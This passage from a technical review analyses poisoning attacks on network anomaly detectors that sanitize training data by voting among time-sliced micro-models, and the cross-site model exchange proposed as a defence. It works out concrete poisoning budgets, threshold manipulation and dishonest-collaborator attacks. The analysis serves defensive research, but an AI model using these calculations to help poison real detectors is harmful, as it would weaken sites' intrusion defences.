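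The drop in detection on www1 came from the automatic slices, not the threshold. When Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues fixed the slices at one, three or six hours and let the method choose only V, detection stayed at 100%. When they fixed V and used the automatic slices, it fell to 94.94% or 92.92%, depending on the threshold. The average slice length is very unlikely to be the cause, since it lies between one hour and three, and both worked. The difference is a handful of packets of four known kinds, so it may be an accident of where the slice boundaries fell.

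Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues describe the method as independent of the detector, but these results are for Anagram only. The rate of new n-grams is a natural measure for a detector that stores n-grams. Payl, one of the detectors they planned to try next, may need much more traffic before its averages for every payload length are reliable.

### Replacing old micro-models

Settings that suit a site now may stop suiting it because of concept drift, which is legitimate change over time in what is normal. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a study of attack detection in network traffic, distinguishes concept drift from data drift, in which the same behaviors continue and only their frequency changes. More visitors to an existing page would be data drift. A redesigned search form that sends different fields would be concept drift, and a detector trained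 on the old form will flag every use of the new one.

Such changes are common. For *Protecting a Moving Target*, Maggi, Robertson and colleagues visited pages of 2,264 public websites every hour for two and a half months in early 2009. The number of forms changed on 922 of the sites (41%), and the number of input fields changed on 660. They also compared versions of Yahoo! Mail and YouTube and found new features that sent new parameters to the server.

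*Online Training and Sanitization of AD Systems*, by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, proposed in 2007 to retire old micro-models as new ones arrive. The 2009 system does this by keeping a set of 25. When a slice ends, its micro-model replaces the oldest one in the set. The 25 micro-models then vote on the packets in their slices, and the packets that pass train a new sanitized model, which screens traffic until the next slice ends. The system recalculates V each time.

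Updating the model takes little computation. On a four-core machine, one update for www1 took about six minutes and twenty seconds, while a new slice ended only about every two hours. Most of the update time went to testing old packets against the new micro-model and rebuilding the sanitized model. The system must also store the raw packets of all 25 slices, about 275 megabytes of requests for www1.

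Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues first compared the rolling version with a static model, built once and never updated, over the original 500 hours. Rolling updates made little difference. Detection on www1 rose from 94.68% to 98.37% with almost the same false positive rate, while the false positive rate on lists doubled from 0.13% to 0.26%. They concluded that the traffic had not changed fundamentally in those three weeks. The false positive rates on www1 were around 0.6% because this test included media files, whose bytes look close to random. These files pushed the alert rate to 30% in a few slices, and the researchers recommend sending them to a separate detector.

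A second test added traffic recorded at the same site months later. The alert rate jumped for both models where the new traffic began. The static model continued to flag about 7% of packets, which would mean more than 500 alerts an hour at www1's usual volume. The rolling model's alert rate fell back below 1% once its micro-models had incorporated the new traffic.

This shows that updating reduces alerts after a large change, but Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues report no detection rate for the later traffic, so we can't tell whether the updated model still caught attacks. The alert rate would also fall if the model had learned an attack as normal.

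### Drift and slow poison look the same to the vote

The rolling version accepts a change once it has appeared in enough slices. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues concede that they "cannot distinguish between a legitimate change and a long-lasting attack" that slowly pollutes most of the micro-models. An attacker may introduce malicious content as slowly as legitimate drift, or more slowly.

This takes little time under the passing condition p ≥ 1 − V. With 25 micro-models and V = 0.35, an attack in 16 slices scores 9/25 = 0.36, so the vote removes it. An attack in 17 slices scores 0.32 and stays. If the detector is Anagram, 17 identical packets are enough, one in each slice. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues say the 25 micro-models span about 75 hours, which implies three-hour slices, so 17 slices last 51 hours. At the average length of the automatic slices on www1, the attacker would need only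 about 40 hours.

To keep the attack in the model after that, the attacker has to be present in 17 of any 25 slices. With three-hour slices, this means sending five or six packets a day.

The same arithmetic applies to a legitimate change. When the site launches a new search form, the detector flags the form's distinctive requests for about two days before the vote accepts them. An operator can shorten this delay by using fewer micro-models or a higher V, but poison then gets in faster too. With the V of 0.02 chosen for lists, an attack must appear in all 25 slices to be accepted, but so must the new form, and the vote would reject the form if nobody used it for a single night.

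Ciocarlie suggests shortening the delay by grouping similar micro-models into clusters and letting only the newest member of each cluster vote, with a weight equal to the cluster's size. She left this for future work, and it looks risky against a deliberate attacker. If 20 of 25 micro-models form one cluster, the newest of them has 80% of the vote. A single attack packet in the latest slice would probably not change that micro-model enough to move it out of the cluster, but an Anagram micro-model trained on that packet would accept the attack, so the attack would score at most 0.20.

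The poison does raise alerts while it accumulates, because the current sanitized model still flags it. An attacker who needs 17 slices will cause about 16 alerts before the vote accepts the poison as normal. On www1, at the rolling version's false positive rate of 0.62%, those alerts would be mixed with roughly 2,450 false ones over the same 51 hours. A shadow server that examined every flagged packet might recognize them. But a poison packet only has to share most of its n-grams with the later attack, and if it does not work as an attack itself, the shadow server would not detect it.

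Common drift detectors, which compare recent data with older data and signal when the distribution has changed, can't be relied on to separate the two cases. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) distinguishes valid drift from adversarial drift, which a malicious party causes on purpose, and finds that the statistical tests in these detectors offer no robustness to poisoning. Adversarial drift can hinder or exaggerate a model's adaptation to real changes, or steer it in the wrong direction. An attacker can also inject it during a valid drift, when real changes multiply the rolling vote's alerts and the first poison packets could hide among them.

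*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that commonly used drift detectors can miss a change if the stream follows certain patterns. Even a perfect drift detector would show only that the data changed, not who changed it or why.

### Whether an attacker can influence the calibration

An attacker can reach every slice without knowing where the boundaries fall. No automatic slice is shorter than 100 minutes, so one packet every 100 minutes, or about 15 a day, is enough. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues say that an attacker must know, guess or find by brute force how the system follows drift, but in practice the attacker can do without most of this knowledge.

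The system sets its parameters from traffic that outsiders can send, so an attacker might also try to shift the parameters. The paper reports no test of this, but the formulas show roughly what an attacker would have to do.

An attacker can lengthen a slice by sending a burst of random bytes, but can't shorten it below the minimum. If the new n-grams in one window make up about 40% of all those in the slice so far, the standard deviation of the ten rates stays above 0.1 until that window drops out of the calculation, up to 100 minutes later. Because the automatic method uses weighted voting, lengthening the slices that contain poison would also give their micro-models more influence.

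An attacker can move the threshold more easily. In the earlier example with 200 disputed packets, the method chose V = 0.05. Suppose the attacker adds 250 copies of one packet, spread over 40% of the slices, so that each copy scores 0.60. There are now 450 disputed packets. At V = 0.05 the vote keeps 150 of them, and p(V) − V is 0.28. At V = 0.60 it keeps 400, and the difference is 0.29. The method therefore chooses 0.60, and the attacker's packet passes although it is absent from most of the slices. With 25 micro-models, the attacker would need to add packets to only ten slices, which cover 30 hours.

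The attacker may need fewer copies. The code in Ciocarlie's thesis sets V from the first fifth of the data and applies it to the rest, so the attacker could concentrate about 50 copies in that fifth and send one in each remaining slice.

The manipulation is detectable because it lowers the maximum of p(V) − V from 0.70 to 0.29. A high threshold always comes with a low maximum, since p(V) can't exceed 1. An operator could easily block this route by rejecting thresholds with a low maximum or by capping V. A patient attacker would probably not use it anyway, because sending 17 packets over two days takes less effort and is much harder to notice than sending hundreds to finish a day earlier.

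### Evidence that the attacker does not supply

A defender who can't tell from traffic alone whether a change is legitimate needs another source of information. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues name two: alerts from other sites and the protected server's responses.

The simplest server response to use is an error page. Ciocarlie's error-page filter would stop poison packets that request nonexistent pages, but she did not test it against slow poison.

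Ciocarlie also proposes sending a random sample of the training packets to the shadow server, about as many as the detector flags by mistake. If one is an attack, the system rebuilds the micro-models without similar packets. She intends this for attackers who know little about the system and have to send poison at a high rate. It works slowly when the poison is spread thinly. With a sample of 0.62%, the chance of examining at least one of the 17 packets is about 10%. If the attacker then sends five or six a day to stay in the model, the chance of catching one of these within a month is about 64%, if the packets trigger the shadow server's safeguards. For better-informed attackers, she suggests examining the packets that the detector classifies with the least certainty. But Anagram gives an exact copy of a learned attack a score of zero, so its classification would not be uncertain enough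 for it to be examined.

A stronger version ties updates to changes inside the system. In a trial on www1, Ciocarlie built a separate small model for each of 23,879 static files. When someone adds, edits or deletes a file, the system updates only that file's model. An outsider can't create a file by requesting it, so repeated requests for a nonexistent page will never make the system treat them as normal. In a day of real traffic, the models matched all legitimate requests with their responses, and only malformed requests and requests for nonexistent files caused alerts. The trial covered only static files. For pages that a program generates from a database, she describes a design but reports no results. She also assumes that the changes to files and databases are harmless.

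Maggi and colleagues built the most developed check of this kind. Their detector reads the pages a web application sends to visitors, because the links and forms in each page list most of what a visitor can legitimately do next. When a page contains a link to an unknown address or a form with a new field, the detector creates a model for it before the first request arrives. If the form offers a fixed menu, the detector also records the permitted values. Using the new field then causes no alert. A request for a new address or field that has not appeared in any page remains suspicious, however often someone repeats it.

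The test used 58.7 million requests to 823 web applications, with artificial changes added. The table lists the false alerts that these changes caused.

| Type of change | Without reading responses | With reading responses | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sequences of pages | 6,749 | 0 | 100% |
| New parameters | 6,750 | 0 | 100% |
| Changed parameter values | 5,785 | 4,821 | 16.6% |
| Total | 19,284 | 4,821 | 75% |

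The two perfect scores are less impressive than they look because Maggi and colleagues inserted the changes into the requests and edited the server's pages to match, so the pages always contained the evidence the method needs. Real pages often build their links and forms with scripts that run in the visitor's browser, and the detector does not run these scripts.

The third row matters most for poisoning. All 1,000 attacks in their test set, which were injections of scripts, database commands and system commands, were in parameter values. A form with a free text field shows that the site expects text there but not what the text should look like, so if an attacker slowly poisons the field's values, nothing in the server's pages contradicts them. Reading responses therefore prevents poisoning through new addresses and new fields, but not through parameter values, the most common place for an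 injection attack.

The method also assumes that nobody has compromised the application. Maggi and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to take control of the server to plant a misleading link, and that the detector would flag the requests needed to do so. This seems too optimistic for forums and other sites where visitors can post links. A visitor could post a link to the site itself with attack text in a parameter. Because the detector trains on the values in links it finds in outgoing pages, it would learn the attack text as a legitimate value. The attacks in the Columbia traffic targeted a forum program of this kind.

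Their experiment measured false alerts from legitimate changes, using training data from which a signature scanner had removed the known attacks. It therefore does not show how well the server's responses would hold back an attacker who poisons the training data over weeks. A later outline from the Columbia research, *A General Self-Adaptive Cyber Security Framework*, still acknowledges that a well-equipped attacker with inside knowledge can change what the detector learns, and proposes getting the missing evidence from collaborating sites.

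## Poison in most slices, and the exchange of models between sites

By the passing condition, the vote should keep an attack that appears in every slice. Cretu and colleagues tested this on their three university servers. They put a packet from mirela, one of the four forum attacks in their traffic, into the data of all 100 micro-models and into the second recording, which the vote cleans. They used the Anagram detector with three-hour slices, weighted voting and V = 0.35. All figures are in percent.

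| Server | Detection, no poison | Detection, poisoned | False positives, no poison | False positives, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 100 | 29.29 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| www | 100 | 38.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| lists | 100 | 35.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The detector missed more than 60% of the attacks on each server. Its false positive rate stayed the same or fell slightly, so an operator who watched only the number of false alerts would not have noticed the problem. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because every micro-model accepts the packet. The packet therefore scores 0, and the vote keeps items with that score even at V = 0.

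### How little poison this takes

Cretu and colleagues do not state how many copies they put into each slice. If they used one per slice and one in the second recording, the total was 101 packets. At the packet rate of the test period, www1 received about 3.1 million packets in the 400 hours of training data, so the poison share ε was roughly 0.003%. The estimate is 0.004% for www and 0.1% for lists, a much quieter server. The real shares may have been a little more than twice as high, because the reported total of four million packets in 500 hours implies that the training traffic was lighter than the test traffic. Even then, ε on the two busy servers would have been below 0.01%, while the smallest dose that Ozbek and colleagues gave their industrial detectors was 1%. So little poison is enough because the vote counts slices rather than packets, and Anagram needs only one copy per slice.

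Poisoning with one kind of attack also hid attacks of other kinds. In a later experiment, Cretu and colleagues poisoned each server with each of the four attacks in turn, and detection on www1 averaged 44.94%. If each attack had hidden only its own kind, detection would have averaged 75%. All four attacks target the same forum program and presumably share much of their text, so a detector trained on one is more likely to classify the others as normal.

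A site could test a newly trained detector for this kind of damage. Ciocarlie discusses a proposal by Barreno and others to keep a test set of known intrusions, variants of them, and random items that resemble them. If the detector misses an unusually large share of the set, someone may have poisoned the detector. A set that included older attacks on the forum program would probably have exposed the mirela poison. Ciocarlie doubts that the idea suits her purpose, because it requires labeled data and new attacks usually look different from known ones.

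### Poison that never repeats

Attackers can also vary their poison with a polymorphic engine, which rewrites shellcode, the machine code that an exploit makes its target run, for each attack so that the copies have no fixed signature. Cretu and colleagues generated 2,100 samples of shellcode with CLET, a popular polymorphic engine. They put 20 samples into each of the 100 slices for www1 and the other 100 into the second recording. Every micro-model labeled the 100 samples in the second recording abnormal, the vote removed them all, and the final detector performed exactly as it had without the poison.

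The samples had too little in common. On average, 82% of their n-grams were new to the micro-models, even though each micro-model had trained on 20 other samples. Anagram's limit is 40%, so the share of familiar n-grams would have had to rise from 18% to 60% for a micro-model to accept a sample. This is why about 2,100 packets failed where roughly 100 identical ones had succeeded. An attacker who poisons every slice must also repeat content across slices to defeat the vote.

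Cretu and colleagues conclude that local voting can handle most common polymorphic attacks. The test supports this for shellcode from one engine on one server, but shellcode is only part of an exploit, and the rest often can't vary much. For example, a web attack has to name the vulnerable page and parameter. In *Cross-domain Collaborative Anomaly Detection*, a 2011 study of attacks on university web servers, Boggs, Hiremagalore and colleagues argue that the web protocol and each application's input format limit how far an attacker can disguise a request. If the variants therefore share 60% of their n-grams, the vote counts them as the same attack.

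Highly varied content also works poorly as poison. If a micro-model trained on 20 samples does not recognize the twenty-first, a few samples in the final training data would probably not make the detector accept a new one either. An attacker who wants Anagram to miss an attack therefore has good reason to repeat the same content.

### Why sites exchange abnormal models

A site that has received an attack in nearly every slice has no evidence in its own traffic that the attack is unusual, but another site may have some. Cretu and colleagues therefore propose cross-site sanitization, in which sites exchange abnormal models describing the data their votes removed. Suppose an attack is in 90 of 100 slices at site A but only 5 at site B. The vote at A keeps the attack, while the vote at B removes it and B's abnormal model records it. A can then use B's model to find and remove the attack from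 its own training data. The idea has a precedent in banking, where the JAM project found that banks detected fraud much better when they shared models of fraudulent transactions.

The sites exchange abnormal models rather than normal ones, because the same attack looks similar wherever it arrives, while normal traffic is specific to each site. Boggs and colleagues later measured this difference by storing each model as a Bloom filter, the bit array that Anagram uses, and calculating what share of the set bits two filters had in common. Over eight weeks, normal models from the same server shared more than 40% of their set bits on average. Between Columbia University and George Mason University, normal models shared only 3.00%, while abnormal models shared more, though still only 10.14%.

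Exchanging normal models would also spread poison. If site A accepted everything that site B's model classifies as normal, anything an attacker had trained B's model to accept would also pass at A.

### Direct and indirect differencing

Once a site has received abnormal models, it has to subtract them from its own sanitized model. Cretu and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Direct differencing works on the models themselves:

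M_cross = M_san − (M_abn,1 ∪ M_abn,2 ∪ …)

Here M_san is the site's own sanitized model, M_abn,1, M_abn,2, ... are the abnormal models from the other sites, and M_cross is the result. For Anagram, whose model is a set of n-grams, the site deletes every n-gram that also occurs in any of the abnormal models.

This makes no sense for a detector like Payl, which stores averages. Indirect differencing works with any detector because it goes back to the packets:

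1. Test every packet of the second recording against the site's own sanitized model and continue with those it accepts.
2. Test these packets against each abnormal model from the other sites.
3. If at least one abnormal model recognizes a packet, move the packet to the training data for a new abnormal model.
4. Train the new sanitized model on the remaining packets.

Cretu and colleagues found it hardest to decide when an abnormal model should count as recognizing a packet. They inverted the usual limit of 40% to 60%, so a packet is recognized and removed if the abnormal model already contains at least 40% of the packet's n-grams. Judging from the scores of the poison packets, requiring a 50% overlap would have worked as well.

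They tested both methods on the same three servers, poisoning one server at a time with one of the four attacks. The table gives averages over the attacks. The rows for removed n-grams are calculated from the model sizes that Cretu and colleagues report.

| | www1 | www | lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, poisoned | 44.94% | 51.78% | 47.53% |
| Detection, after either kind of differencing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
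| False positives, poisoned | 0.10% | 0.27% | 0.25% |
| False positives, after direct differencing | 0.24% | 0.71% | 0.48% |
| False positives, after indirect differencing | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| N-grams removed, direct | 64,777 | 44,180 | 6,655 |
| N-grams removed, indirect | 231 | 201 | 179 |
| Running time, direct | 14 seconds | 26 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Running time, indirect | 33 minutes | 29 minutes | 11 minutes |

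(Ciocarlie's thesis gives slightly different false positive rates. The main difference is on lists, with 0.10% before cleaning and 0.16% after direct differencing.)

Both ways restored detection completely, but direct differencing raised the number of false alerts. On www, they grew from about 1,800 to 4,700 in 100 hours of traffic. The increase occurred because nearly all of the n-grams that direct differencing deleted did not need to be removed. Indirect differencing made every attack detectable again by removing 231 n-grams from the model for www1, about as many as a short packet contains, while direct differencing removed 280 times as many.

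These deletions affect legitimate content because an abnormal model contains everything that was too rare at its own site, and most of that is harmless. The abnormal model of www1 held about 2.3 million n-grams, twice as many as its sanitized model, and four kinds of forum attack can account for only a tiny part of them. Suppose someone occasionally types a student's surname into the search page on www, and the vote there rejects the request as unusual. On www1, the same surname is part of the address of the student's home page and occurs every day. When www1 subtracts the abnormal model of www, it deletes the surname's n-grams, and requests for that home page start to look less normal.

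Indirect differencing largely avoids this, because the site removes a packet only if it shares at least 40% of its n-grams with an abnormal model. The site has to keep the raw packets and use more computing time, but half an hour is not much if a new slice ends about every two hours. These results give little reason to prefer direct differencing if the site still has its packets.

### Which sites can help

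The recovery to 100% depended heavily on the design of the experiment. Cretu and colleagues poisoned only one of the three hosts at a time. Since all three received the same four attacks in their ordinary traffic, both clean hosts could supply an abnormal model that contained the attack. The experiment shows that subtraction works when a neighbor's abnormal model contains the attack, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen.

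The passing condition from the single-site vote makes this more precise. Let p be the share of a collaborating site's slices that contain the attack.

- If p ≥ 1 − V, the site has learned the attack itself and can't help.
- If p is greater than zero but less than 1 − V, the vote has removed the attack, and the site's abnormal model contains it.
- If p = 0, the site has never received the attack, and its abnormal model contains no trace of it.

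A poisoned site therefore needs at least one collaborator that has received the attack, but not too often. An attacker can prevent this by poisoning all the sites or by attacking only the target.

Cretu and colleagues mainly address an attacker who poisons every site. The attacker would have to identify all the collaborators and run the same training attack on each of them during the same period, which they expect to take considerable knowledge and resources. Ciocarlie adds that this would be very demanding even for someone with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that the sites might notice that the attacks come from the same addresses. She mentions botnets of up to 350,000 machines.

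An attacker may indeed find it hard to learn which sites are collaborating if they keep their membership secret, but the attack needs only modest resources. An attacker can defeat a vote of 100 micro-models at V = 0.35 with 66 packets, one of them in the second recording. For 100 collaborating sites, that makes 6,600 packets spread over more than two weeks. If each packet came from a different machine, the attack would use less than 2% of a botnet that size, and no two sites would record the same address. An attacker who doesn't know the members could also send the packets to a much larger number of servers and hope to include them all.

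An attacker who targets a single site is harder to defend against. Cretu and colleagues expect that the resources needed for a long-lasting attack will restrict it to a few hosts or networks, and that in a large enough group some sites will have received the attack without their models learning to treat it as normal. That is plausible for worms and for people who scan the internet for vulnerable servers. But someone who prepares a packet for one company's web application has no reason to send it anywhere else, and if they don't, exchanging models won't help, however many sites take part.

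More collaborators are useful against attacks that do spread. If each has an independent 10% chance of having caught a given attack, the chance that at least one can help is 19% with two collaborators and 88% with 20. Independence is a fair assumption for background attacks, but not for an attacker who chooses where to send the poison.

### Dishonest collaborators

Ciocarlie assumes that the collaborating sites fully trust each other. A dishonest site can fill its abnormal model with n-grams from another site's ordinary traffic. The receiving site subtracts every abnormal model it gets from its normal model, so a single dishonest site can make it delete legitimate content. Differencing only removes content from the normal model, so the dishonest site can't use it to add an attack. The direct damage is more false alerts on legitimate traffic, and enough of them can make a detector useless.

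An outsider might do the same without joining the group. An attacker could copy a typical request for site A and send it to site B within a single slice. If the request is unusual at B, the vote there removes it, and B honestly reports it as abnormal. Site A then deletes the content from its own model. Indirect differencing offers no obvious protection, because the copied packets closely match A's real traffic. Cretu and colleagues did not test this attack.

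They recognize that a hostile collaborator could exploit the deletions, but consider a defense beyond the scope of their work. For future research, they suggest Byzantine robustness, meaning that a system keeps working even if some participants send arbitrary or malicious data, and a reputation system, which gives more trust to members with a good record. As they point out, an attacker could take over a trustworthy member after it has joined, so a good record offers only limited protection.

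A shadow server could settle disagreements between models. When a site's own model accepts a packet that another site's abnormal model recognizes, the site would send the packet to its shadow server and remove it only if it is an attack. This would stop false accusations, since a copied legitimate request does no harm on the shadow server. However, it would also let through poison that is not itself a working attack, so the site has to choose between trusting its collaborators and keeping such poison.

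A site could also require several collaborators to reject the same content before it removes anything. One dishonest member could then do no damage alone, but several honest members would have to catch each attack. A single attacker might join under several names (a Sybil attack), so the rule works only if the group controls who joins.

Privacy is another obstacle to sharing, since rejected traffic can contain personal data. Cretu and colleagues suggest encodings that hide the content, and Boggs and colleagues use Bloom filters. The recipient can test whether a particular request is in the filter but can't read its contents directly. Boggs and colleagues cite earlier work that found extraction infeasible. That seems optimistic for 5-grams, because someone who knows four bytes of a request can test all 256 possibilities for the next one and continue from there. A dishonest member could also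 test a planned attack against the filters to learn which sites have already caught it.

### Eleven weeks at two universities

Boggs and colleagues tested collaboration between real organizations. They recorded requests to one web server at Columbia and one at George Mason for eight weeks in October and November 2010, then recorded for another three weeks in December with a second George Mason server added. The recordings included more than 180 million packets, about four million of which contained user input. The sites used Anagram with micro-model voting and automatic settings.

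The study was mainly about confirming alerts. Each site shared the requests that its detector had flagged, and the system reported a request as an attack if at least two sites had flagged nearly the same content. To match, two requests had to share 80% of their n-grams and have similar lengths. The sites also exchanged abnormal models to clean their training data, but Boggs and colleagues do not report how much this contributed.

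The table shows the matched alerts, which the researchers classified by hand. In the rows marked "after the first week", the system ignored content that had already caused an alert during that week.

| Alerts counted | Distinct attacks | Distinct harmless requests | All harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November, two sites agree | 351 | 64 | 46,653 |
| The same, after the first week | 263 | 13 | 362 |
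| December, two sites agree, after the first week | 89 | 5 | 1,031 |
| December, three sites agree | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Collaboration clearly helps operators, reducing new alerts from about 83 a day for a detector working alone at Columbia to about four. Some of the matched attacks, against a text editor and a forum program, looked much like legitimate requests.

Alerts from two sites can also match on harmless content. In the first row, harmless requests caused 46,653 of the 66,131 matched alerts, or about 71%. The most common was a request that a Microsoft Office plug-in for Internet Explorer sends automatically. Others came from the administration pages of rarely used WordPress blogs. Boggs, Hiremagalore and colleagues had predicted in *Experimental results of cross-site exchange of web content Anomaly Detector alerts* (2010) that such false alerts would recur.

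The best partners for exchanging models would be sites that receive the same attacks but have little ordinary content in common. Sites that run completely different software receive few of the same attacks and can't help each other much. If sites run the same software but use it to different degrees, content that is routine at one will be rare at another. A busy WordPress blog, for example, could have routine content removed from its normal model because that content appears in the abnormal model of a site where WordPress is little used.

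A large organization could exchange models among its own servers if they differ enough. The two servers at George Mason shared only 2.41% of the bits in their normal models, less than either shared with the server at Columbia. This result also makes it less of a concern that all three hosts in the 2008 experiment belonged to one department, although three is still a small number of hosts.

Requiring agreement among three servers removed all the harmless alerts in December but also reduced the number of distinct attacks detected from 89 to 8. The third server had little traffic, so a larger group might miss fewer attacks. Still, this is the best available indication of how many attacks a group would miss if it protected itself against a single dishonest member.

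An attack usually reached the two universities at different times. In the eight-week test, the gap between its first appearances at the two sites averaged about ten and a half days, and the longest was 49 days. These gaps give a site time to warn others, but they are a problem for the rolling version of the vote, which covers only about 75 hours. By the time an attack reaches the second site, the first site's current abnormal model may no longer contain it. Sites would have to keep old abnormal models as well, and with direct differencing each additional model deletes more legitimate content.

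Another weakness appeared on real traffic, where the micro-models sometimes voted to keep everything. This left the site's abnormal model empty, so the site had nothing to share with its collaborators.

The study provides little evidence about deliberate poisoning. Boggs and colleagues injected no attacks and did not test a dishonest site. They could not calculate a true detection rate because nobody knew all the attacks in the traffic. They limit their goal to widespread attacks and leave those on a single site to other methods. Their initial week may help an attacker, since the system ignores whatever caused an alert during that time. They argue that an attack from that week would already have compromised the server, but this does not cover harmless-looking poison that resembles a later attack, or a server that becomes vulnerable only after an update.

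They suggest running different detectors at different sites to counter attackers who disguise their requests as normal traffic. This should also make poisoning harder. An attacker would probably need more poison per slice for Payl than for Anagram, so a Payl server might catch an attack that an Anagram server has learned to treat as normal. The sites would then have to exchange alerts or packets instead of models, because they can't subtract one detector's model from another's.

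### Sites that build a common model

Exchanging abnormal models fails when several servers run the same application. A load balancer spreads visitors over them, so each receives only part of the normal traffic. Each server's abnormal model then includes requests that are routine for the application but rare on that server, and subtracting these models would remove much of what is normal. Whalen, Boggs and Stolfo therefore merge the normal models in *Model Aggregation for Distributed Content Anomaly Detection*.

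Merging Bloom filters across servers takes two steps. Each server first trains several filters on different periods and keeps only the bits set in enough of them, a vote over time like the one between micro-models. A central computer then combines all the servers' results, keeping every bit set by at least one server. In a simulation with 25 servers that used only the combining step, the merged models performed about as well as a single detector that received all the traffic.

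Whalen and colleagues trained these models on normal content, so their results do not show how poison affects merging. The second step looks risky because if an attack gets through the vote on one server, the combined model contains its bits, and every server then accepts it. Keeping only the bits that several servers have set would reduce the danger, but it would also remove requests that only one server receives.

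Most recent work on shared detectors uses federated learning, in which participants train a common model by exchanging model updates instead of data. The usual procedure averages all the updates without checking them. *BRFID* (2026) warns that one malicious participant can then sharply reduce detection for the whole group. It also cites a 2026 review which found that work on federated intrusion detection focuses on privacy and accuracy and assumes honest participants. The experiments in *BRFID* test label flipping, in which a participant deliberately mislabels its training examples, so they apply to detectors that learn from labeled data. Nobody seems to have tested the exchange of abnormal models among dishonest participants yet.

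For unlabeled data, *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* uses a known weakness of federated learning, which tends to underrepresent patterns that only a few participants have. Contaminated data from a few compromised devices therefore has little influence on the shared model, and a selection step keeps anomalous updates out of it. The method maintained its detection performance as the proportion of anomalies grew.

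This is in effect a vote across sites instead of across time, and it has similar limits. Legitimate behavior that occurs at only a few sites will have little influence, and poison that has reached most sites will look normal. The selection step is also hard to get right if the sites differ. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defenses, notes that differences in data can make honest updates look anomalous, and that attackers may exploit this. A dishonest site can hide among such updates if the group accepts them, but rejecting them discards information about normal traffic at the most unusual honest sites.

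## Time slices, random subsets and other ways to divide the data

Apart from the detector, the vote on the Columbia traffic required choosing how to divide the training data among the small models and how many models must flag an item before the vote removes it. Cretu and colleagues divided the data by time. Most later methods, which come from work on images, machine sensors and tables, divide it at random, let the pieces overlap or don't divide it at all. These choices largely determine how much poisoned data an attacker needs and how long it takes to deliver.

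### Slices, random subsets and overlapping windows

Suppose a site trains 100 models on 300 hours of traffic, and one copy of an attack packet is enough to make a model accept that attack. This is roughly how Anagram behaves. If the site cuts the traffic into consecutive slices, a burst of 60 attack packets within one slice corrupts only one model. If the site instead deals the packets at random into 100 subsets, each attack packet has a 99% chance of missing any given subset. On average, k packets then corrupt

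100 · (1 − 0.99ᵏ)

models, so the same burst corrupts about 45.

The result reverses when the attacker sends 100 packets, one per time slice. All 100 time-based models are then trained on attack packets, but only about 63 of the random-subset models are, because some subsets receive several of the packets and others receive none.

Time periods can also overlap. With 100 windows of 15 hours, each starting three hours after the previous one and wrapping around at the end of the recording, every packet lies in five windows. The burst corrupts five models, and the 100 spread-out packets corrupt all 100, though 20 packets would have been enough. In return, each model trains on five times as much traffic.

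Random subsets offer little protection against an attack that sends many packets. A worm that sends 500 packets in an hour reaches about 99 of the 100 subsets, even though nobody designed it to defeat a vote. At V = 0.35, a deliberate attacker must corrupt 65 models, which takes about 104 packets with random subsets, and all of them can arrive within minutes. With time slices, 65 packets are enough, but the attacker has to spread them over about eight days. Sending 39 extra packets is easy when the server receives 2.3 million in that recording, whereas a week's delay gives the operator some chance to notice. Time slices are therefore the better defense for a detector like Anagram. A site could run both votes and remove whatever either one rejects, but about 104 packets spread over eight days would usually defeat both.

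Random subsets do treat legitimate traffic more fairly, because they remove content that is rare overall, whereas time slices remove content that is confined to a few periods. The nightly backup that risks removal under time slices would, at 20 requests a night, appear in about 91 of the random subsets, so a random vote would keep it. Random subsets also help when the site redesigns a search form halfway through the recording, since nearly all of them contain both versions, while half of the time slices lack the new one.

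### How many objections should remove an item

Two common voting rules come from research on mislabeled data. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, first published in 1999, Brodley and Friedl (2011) split each dataset into four parts and trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbor classifier and a linear classifier on three of them. They used the trained models to predict the labels in the fourth part, and repeated this until each part had been held out once. The majority filter removes an item if more than half of the models predict a different label from the recorded one, and the consensus filter removes it only if all of them do.

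A third rule removes an item if any model flags it. (Some later papers call this rule "consensus" too, because all models must vote to keep the item.) Let g be the chance that a model flags a good item and b the chance that it fails to flag a bad one. If m models make errors independently, the rules compare as follows. The percentages are for three models with g = b = 20%.

| What removes an item | Good items removed | Bad items kept |
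|---|---|---|
| Any objection | 1 − (1 − g)ᵐ = 48.8% | bᵐ = 0.8% |
| A majority | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All models objecting | gᵐ = 0.8% | 1 − (1 − b)ᵐ = 48.8% |

Brodley and Friedl derived the formulas for the last two rules, and the formula for the first mirrors them. They tested both filters on five datasets, randomly swapping labels between classes that experts considered easy to confuse. On satellite land-cover data with a nominal noise level of 5%, the majority filter removed 16% of the correctly labeled items and kept 5% of the mislabeled ones. The consensus filter removed 6% and kept 14%. At 40% noise, the majority filter removed 29% and kept 37%, while the consensus filter removed 10% and kept 66%.

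The models' errors were clearly not independent. At the lowest noise level, the nearest-neighbor classifier flagged 18% of the good items. If the other two models had similar error rates and the errors were independent, all three would have flagged only about 0.6%, a tenth of what the consensus filter removed. The models tend to misclassify the same unusual but correct items.

An extreme case comes from a dataset on bush fires in Australia. Most days had no fire, and the others were rated by severity. With no noise added to the data, the majority filter cut the number of training examples with a fire from 972 to about 49. Overall accuracy still improved, because a classifier that always predicts "no fire" is right on about 70% of days. An anomaly detector that loses its rare legitimate examples can also look accurate if nobody tests it on such examples.

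Brodley and Friedl recommend the majority filter when data is plentiful, because keeping bad items generally hurt accuracy more than losing good ones. Poisoning strengthens the case for strict rules. The next table lists how many attack packets the attacker needs for the vote to keep the attack in the example with 100 models. Every model without a copy of the attack in its training data flags it.

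| What removes an item | Consecutive slices | Random subsets, on average | Overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any objection | 100 | 519 | 20 |
| More than 35 objections (V = 0.35) | 65 | 104 | 13 |
| More than 50 objections | 50 | 69 | 10 |
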